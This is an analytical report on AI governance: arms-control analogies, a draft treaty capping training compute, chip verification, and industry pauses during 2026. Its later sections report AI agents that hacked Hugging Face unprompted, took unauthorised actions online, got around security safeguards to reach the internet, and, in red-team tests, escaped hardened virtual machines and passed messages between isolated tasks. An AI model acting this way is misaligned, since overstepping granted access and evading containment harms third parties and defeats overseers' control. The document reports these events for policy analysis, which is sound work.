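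Predictions made in advance would be a fairer test, and at least one such test exists. Crootof wrote in 2015 that states were unlikely to ban autonomous weapons, because the strength of the public campaign was the only factor favouring a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, agreed. More than ten years later, governments have promised only to draw up some kind of rules, which may not be binding. Both forecasts have held up so far, but they were fairly safe, since states seldom agree to limit weapons at all. They also rested on different reasons: Crootof thought these weapons were uniquely effective, while Watts stressed that nobody yet knew how effective they would be. If both reasons lead states to resist a ban, states would accept bans only on weapons they know to be ineffective.

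People who agree on the facts of a case can still draw opposite lessons from it. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic cited the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. Crootof replied that the ban had worked because lasers were well understood and replaceable, and that autonomous weapons were neither. Campaigners also cite the 1997 ban on landmines as a model for a full ban on autonomous weapons. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws instead on the 1996 protocol that restricted how armies used mines, and concludes that regulation would work better than a ban.

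Writers on AI use the nuclear comparison more than any other. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it, and these works often disagree even about the same events. On secrecy, for instance, Grace finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited success in persuading colleagues to keep quiet about fission, though he probably made them more aware of how others might use their work. Ord points to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and doubts that secrecy would gain much time. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy does harm because it damages the trust rivals need to co-operate. Ord also notes that we cannot directly observe how history would have gone otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

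Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz's review included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it leans towards people who already found the comparison worthwhile. But Hatz is probably right about the concepts and the ambitious proposals, since neither benefit requires the technologies to be closely alike.

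A lesson from failure, like a lesson from success, applies to a new case only if the two cases share a cause. Boudreaux and colleagues take the Baruch Plan as a warning against any AI agreement that would lock in one country's lead. That warning applies only if other countries today would reject such an agreement for the reasons the Soviet Union did. They very likely would, but the evidence has to come from how those governments behave now.

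## Does frontier AI meet these conditions?

Restraint lasted mainly where a community lost little by holding back alone, or where someone else made up the loss. Frontier AI meets this condition poorly. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many militaries see AI as "game-changing" and are investing in it. Like electricity, AI also has many uses, so a state that gave it up alone could fall behind in industry and science as well as in weapons.

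Some parties have substitutes. Most countries could rent a leading country's models instead of building their own, much as Japan relies on American nuclear weapons. A hospital could make do with last year's model. Neither option helps the United States or China, which lead the field and each have to worry that a rival will have better models.

The scope of a ban is also hard to define. "No gas" is a clear rule, but Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all military AI to nineteenth-century states renouncing industrialisation. Proposals for a halt therefore aim at superintelligence, which is hard to define in a way inspectors could use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but by the time anyone had confirmed that a system met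 this definition, the ban would have failed.

Software is hard to inspect and easy to copy. A drone's owner can install forbidden software after the inspectors leave. A trained model is a set of files, so it is easy to copy too. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model, but somebody leaked it on the message board 4chan. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without a leak. Open equivalents of the text model GPT-3 and the image model DALL·E appeared within 15 months of the originals.

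### Chips, data centres and a shared danger

Training a frontier model, however, takes a lot of hardware. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). AI chips are often counted in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents would be hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. Intelligence agencies could probably also find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

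Only a few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. This bottleneck is narrower than the one nuclear inspectors work with, because many countries mine uranium. But China is building its own supply chain, and the bottleneck will widen if it succeeds.

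An agreement could also start with just the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, with every other country further behind. The Cold War missile treaties also needed only two parties.

The condition that most favours restraint is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its builder along with everyone else. In the example of two rivals, the harm from a disaster was ten times the builder's gain, so holding back made sense only if the chance of disaster multiplied by the chance of the rival's restraint exceeded one in ten. If the harm from human extinction is a hundred times the gain, the threshold falls to one in a hundred. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. A government that accepted that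 estimate would then hold back if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was more than one in ten. But Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until the danger has passed, potentially for decades, but would allow people to keep using today's models.

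The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto on its executive council. A technical body under the council would co-ordinate inspections, and both countries would also run their own checks. The draft assumes that the two countries could draw or pressure nearly all others into joining.

The central rule limits the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model.

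| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approved methods only, with American and Chinese inspectors present and both agreeing | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

The upper limit is deliberately lower than what developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Between 50 and 100 existing models had passed the limit by then. People could keep using these models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train one further.

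To make the limit enforceable, each country would have 120 days to ensure that every cluster of more than 16 H100s is monitored in a declared data centre. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Large data centres would stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger centre and use it remotely.

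Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

Inside the data centres, inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running one does. If no method gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

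The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build more capable AI with the same number of operations. The restrictions cover research on training general-purpose models more efficiently, spreading training across many small sites, and designing better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet Union misled Western governments for more than a decade about a germ-weapons programme of about that size, although those governments had no right to inspect it.

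The draft's main strength is that it relies on counting the chips in a building, which inspectors can often do even though they can't tell whether a model is too dangerous. Its main weakness is that compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the upper limit a year after they wrote could match DeepSeek-V3. The treaty's director-general could therefore lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. This avoids the problem with the old Hague rules, which new weapons soon made outdated. But the two countries could end up arguing about the limits every year.

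### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still impose limits like these if they decided to later. He helped write the draft treaty and is not the Barnett who wrote for Mechanize.

His answer depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. To prevent training, a government has to watch a limited number of large sites, but to stop people from running a dangerous model, it would have to watch small clusters everywhere. Barnett therefore thinks governments have to act before anyone trains such a model. He would also have them prevent the training of a model that is harmless in itself but good enough at AI research to help build a dangerous one.

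Deleting the model afterwards would not solve the problem. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many different chips. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors can't account for copies as they did for South Africa's uranium, because copying a model uses up no material. If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model that could run on a small cluster, it might be impossible to stop people from using it.

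Falling compute requirements would also weaken control over training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today would need between about 1,700 and 33,000 a year from now, if the type of chip and the length of the training run stayed the same.

| Yearly fall | Chips needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
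|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 | Fewer than one |

If the number of chips needed for the run falls tenfold each year, it will reach 100 after three years, about the size at which Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become quite hard to find. A year later the run will need only ten chips, which the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. If the number falls threefold each year, it would take about eight years to drop below the treaty's limit of 16.

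Tenfold a year is on the fast side. The International AI Safety Report gives a range of two to six times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets about 6 by one method and 9 (range 3 to 40) by another.

A treaty might itself slow this fall. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed or replaced well-known improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute a model then needed. An earlier study estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest seems to have come from changes that help more as training runs get larger, above all the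 switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, some of the measured progress happened only because developers kept using more chips, and a cap on the size of runs would stop progress of that kind. The experiments used very small models, so the results for large ones are extrapolations.

Barnett describes other ways to lose control. Chips could spread to many more countries, or governments that expected a ban could stockpile them in secret. Economies could come to depend on AI, and AI companies could gain enough influence to block limits. He thinks a refusal to accept inspectors could be reversed later, but better training methods or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

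Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do once it is trained. Barnett therefore recommends acting early and does not say when it will be too late. This argument applies equally well in any year, so a government can't use it to decide when to stop AI development. It better supports the modest steps he wants now, such as tracking chips, limiting the spread of chipmaking equipment, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing time instead of buying chips.

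### Ending a halt, and reassuring a rival

Governments are more likely to accept a halt if they can see how it would end. None of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements Finke reviewed set out conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. The terms mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

Finke considers several tests for relaxing a halt. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the wait preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence about stronger future models, and somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research is the most relevant test, but experts might disagree about how much is enough.

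Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to work out the conditions. If the members can't agree on them in time, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started one. One risk of the five-year term is that the halt could lapse by default, as the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons did.

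In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" to mean limiting how a country uses very powerful AI, not forgoing it. They ask how the United States could build such AI and still convince its rivals that it would never use it to threaten their survival. A rival that wasn't convinced might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

Making a sacrifice to show peaceful intentions does little to convince a rival. An aggressive country would make the same sacrifice as readily as a peaceful one, because it needs to avoid an attack until its AI is ready. A public promise is not much better, since a country may value domination more than the reputation it would lose by breaking its word. Leaders also get replaced, and power may change those who stay. Patell and Guest therefore consider having a country put something valuable where others could seize or destroy it. For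 example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They admit that a sufficiently powerful country might take the chips back.

Patell and Guest think reassurance is very hard if rivals are certain that America will gain an overwhelming advantage and that it will want to exploit it. Reassurance becomes easier if rivals doubt either, because a modest signal may be enough to keep them from attacking.

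This matters for a halt because countries race partly out of fear of domination. But promises are a poor substitute for a shared limit, as Ukraine found when Russia broke the Budapest Memorandum, and they would still require inspections. To be sure that America had no secret AI system, a rival might want to track most of America's compute, which is much of the work that a halt would require.

### Objections to a halt

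Verification might fail, because chips already go missing on a large scale. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). At $500,000 for 16 H100s, that money would buy around 80,000 of them, which could be enough to train a frontier model.

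The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require advanced chips to report their location. A House committee has approved it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, but it was still a proposal in June 2026. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, supports the bill and says engineers have demonstrated a method on H100s that locates a chip by the delay in its signals. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that such checks are unreliable on a large scale and could give hackers a way in. Scher and colleagues don't fully trust remote checks either. They expect it would take two to five years to develop checks that could withstand a hostile government, so their draft relies on on-site inspectors.

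Lamberth and Scharre offer a better reply. They argue that chip controls can leak and still work, because a cheater needs a large number of chips to gain much. This holds while training needs tens of thousands of chips but would not if a hundred were enough, so the case for verification depends on how well the limits on research work.

A halt might also help whoever is behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover everyone, and they accept that America would lose its lead. China, on the other hand, might object that a halt would leave most AI chips in American data centres, where they are now. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to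 the Baruch Plan. But in 1946 only one side had the bomb, whereas China already has models a few months behind the best, so it would give up less in a halt.

People would also lose any benefits better models might have brought. The draft treaty limits this loss by allowing existing models and many specialised ones, but the remaining loss could be enormous over several decades. The refusals of nuclear power and vaccine trials show how easily people overlook this kind of harm. Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they think the alternative risks extinction, so the strength of their reply depends on how accurately they have estimated that risk.

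Enforcing a halt would give governments a lot of power to monitor data centres, track researchers and forbid some kinds of work, and two governments would control the whole system. Scher and colleagues answer that racing is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep nuclear research secret. This is a fair reply if superintelligence is coming soon, but otherwise the halt would create new powers to prevent a concentration of power that was not about to happen.

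The most basic objection is that the danger is in dispute. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world much as earlier technologies did. Narayanan says in slides of the same title that this will happen over decades. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, for example by adding to inequality, and would rather reduce uncertainty about the risks and make society more resilient to them. In a later Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

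They are right about the chokepoint, since every part of the draft treaty depends on training needing a lot of chips. Scher and colleagues reply that resilience has a weakness too, because attacking may take far fewer resources than defending, as could be true of biological weapons. Even if defenders would eventually win, attackers might do terrible damage first.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the world could survive its first serious AI failure and learn from it, as people did with most earlier technologies. Supporters of a halt argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would leave nobody able to learn. The history of restraint can't settle this, because no earlier technology has posed that kind of danger. However, some of Barnett's modest steps should appeal to both sides. He wants governments to protect whistleblowers and require developers to report what their models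 can do, which would also reduce the uncertainty that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

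## Have AI companies and governments held back so far?

In 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a policy of pausing training whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but it would now have to decide each time, under whatever competitive pressure it faced.

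By June the company was raising the idea of a pause that would bind its rivals too. Its research institute had published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors without human help. The essay ended with a call for a slowdown and mentioned a co-ordinated, verified pause. Antitrust law might prevent one, as Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

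### Pauses after accidents

In July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (models that act on their own using software tools) had hacked the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face without being told to. Anthropic had smaller incidents. Its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a British government test, and in another case an outside evaluator set up a test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet.

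On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Simon Willison's weblog. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. None of the signatories promised to slow down.

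OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model improves by trial and error, and it can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

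These were real delays, and OpenAI says the security work was very costly. It also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, an ongoing burden that may matter more over a year than two weeks of lost training. But both companies described their pauses mainly afterwards, so neither pause could have reassured a rival deciding whether to stop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says of the two companies that "neither is stopping". By early September, Anthropic had resumed most of the paused work.

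Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions.

OpenAI paused in August partly because of evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company confirmed this on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the model was so popular that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan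 to save computing power.

### The September proposal

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. The Hugging Face attack also made him worry that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

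His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives an outside team, such as the evaluation group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Co-ordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
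3. **Global co-ordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is one suggested starting point.

Only the first step binds Anthropic. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company committed to this step immediately and unilaterally, and that evaluators may publish their findings without its editorial control. The commitment would make a later limit easier to verify, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to train any model more slowly. Even the full plan would not forgo anything permanently, since Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

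Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He has a point about the research, but a pause also gives governments time for other things, such as negotiating inspections. Barnett's argument about falling compute requirements implies that inspections get harder the longer governments wait, so the best time to control dangerous models may come before the best time to study them.

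The second step could conflict with antitrust law, because rivals who agree to hold back a product look like a cartel. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of co-ordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law that set the limits would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law aren't colluding.

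### Endorsements and objections

The heads of the main competing laboratories backed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer of the Grok models, had conspicuously stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but this time he wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

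None of these statements named a limit, a date or a model that its author would hold back. OpenAI had been more specific three days earlier. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said the company wanted mandatory national rules and would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. He also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it was safe, but that it wasn't happening yet. Like biologists' restraint over mirror life, this pledge requires little sacrifice until somebody can break it.

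Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. If that was the main reason, it was the largest commercial sacrifice anyone announced that weekend. But OpenAI may have had other reasons to delay a listing, and it can still list later.

Critics accused the companies of serving themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, much as the Washington Naval Treaty fixed the ratios between fleets. The plan may still be a good one, since Britain and the United States both gained from the treaty, but companies that are further behind have a reason to distrust it.

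The antitrust request drew particular suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, although they think safety talks can be structured without it.

Karpf's more practical objection is that the plan is weak. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because a government can punish the bank. Like the evaluators, the inspectors in Syria had no such power behind them when they dealt with Assad. Evaluators who can publish do have some power over a company that is about to sell shares, because a bad report might frighten investors, but only while the company keeps letting them in.

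Other critics, including David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would endanger national security by letting adversaries without such scruples catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

Amodei partly accepts the argument about adversaries. He writes that American companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down alone. Finke put that lead at about seven months. If so, a slowdown among democracies could gain at most seven months before Chinese developers caught up, but Amodei wants a year or two. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that slow China down. His plan so depends heavily on its third step, the one companies can influence least.

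### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company announced this pause while it was still under way and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October.

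The pause changed how OpenAI trains models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. This is a good use of a pause, though OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough.

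On 28 September OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called fully rigorous versions an aspiration.

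GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of a company forgoing something it had already built. But OpenAI gave up only one version of a product. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

### Washington and Beijing

The day after OpenAI's announcement, executives of the largest AI companies met President Donald Trump at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures govern how a company manages its models but don't limit what it may build. The government was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

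TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* notes that Trump announced his support for more data centres at the same time as the pact. This fits his administration's AI plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*. A government that expects to win by building faster has little reason to ask its companies to delay.

The same month, Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, on a state visit, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. When Amodei praised the government's diplomacy eleven days later, he mentioned the hotline and encouragement of further co-operation, but no limit on anyone's AI. A hotline can still be useful, because it lets one side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, but took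 almost nine more years to agree to limit their missiles.

Congress had not imposed limits either, and states had done most of the regulating. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and members pressed the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with the threat from AI. At the end of November, Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain.

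### What carried on

During these months the companies also took on obligations that make slowing down more expensive. Anthropic filed to go public in October. In November it disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can hardly meet them without growing a great deal, and it will have to compete for customers with whichever company has the best model.

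Other developers have released model weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are public. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* reports that the French company published the weights in late October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Neither release advanced the state of the art, but a slowdown among the leaders gives developers like these more time to catch up, and Amodei's plan would soon have to cover them.

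On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. Six days later, the Center's newsletter *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

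The complaint about racing is largely fair, because Anthropic's strategy openly depends on being among the leaders. Amodei argues that a leading company can get others to adopt safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The breadth of the signatures is harder to interpret, because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Many of them presumably agreed about Anthropic but not about whether anyone should slow down.

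### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said that no security incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the decision. That sets the delay apart from every earlier pause of the year. The delay is also the closest any company has come to following the September essay.

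Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The effect is likely to be modest. If a company trained such a model every 13 weeks, and each one depended entirely on help from the last, a two-week wait would stretch the cycle to 15 weeks and slow progress by about 13 per cent. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

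*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that includes "speed limits" of this kind, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In early December he said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable freeze that included China. He is reasoning like a player in an assurance game, and his position leaves the first move to governments.

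Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day as Amodei's. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would forgo a capability instead of delaying it. But they want the limits to evolve, and raising them whenever developers get close would be another delay.

### Which conditions were present

| Episode | Kind of restraint | Loss from acting alone | Could rivals check? | Who decided when it ended? |
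|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses | Delay of some training | Weeks of work | Hardly, since the companies described them mainly afterwards | Each company |
| Endorsements of the September essay | Words | None | Nothing to check | Nobody |
| OpenAI's pause of 20 September | Delay of under two weeks | Small | They knew of it but could not inspect it | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | One product forgone | About a month or two of sales of a better model | Yes, because a release is public | OpenAI |
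| White House accord | Words, with promised audits | Small | Partly, if the auditors are independent | Voluntary, so each company |
| US–China hotline | Communication only | None | Nothing to check | No limit to end |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | Delay, at least until January | Possibly more, depending on its length | Perhaps, through embedded evaluators | Anthropic |

The companies held back when they had little to lose by it. OpenAI's two announced pauses lasted about four weeks in total, and both companies remained among the leaders. Two competitors also had similar accidents at about the same time, which reduced the competitive pressure on each. None of these pauses shows what a company would do if it expected a rival to overtake it.

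In the summer and September pauses, the danger also fell partly on the company. A laboratory whose agents break into other people's computers faces angry victims, regulators and investors, so it would have good reason to fix its security even if it had no rivals and no fear of superintelligence. Pausing to fix a malfunction is weaker evidence that companies will hold back from a model that works well and is dangerous mainly to everyone else.

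Anthropic's November delay is the better test because no accident forced it, though conditions favoured waiting. Anthropic had a leading model, its main rival was also calling for limits, and its evaluators had begun work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can wait under roughly these conditions. But waiting is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress, and no outsider yet had the right to inspect all of Anthropic's competitors.
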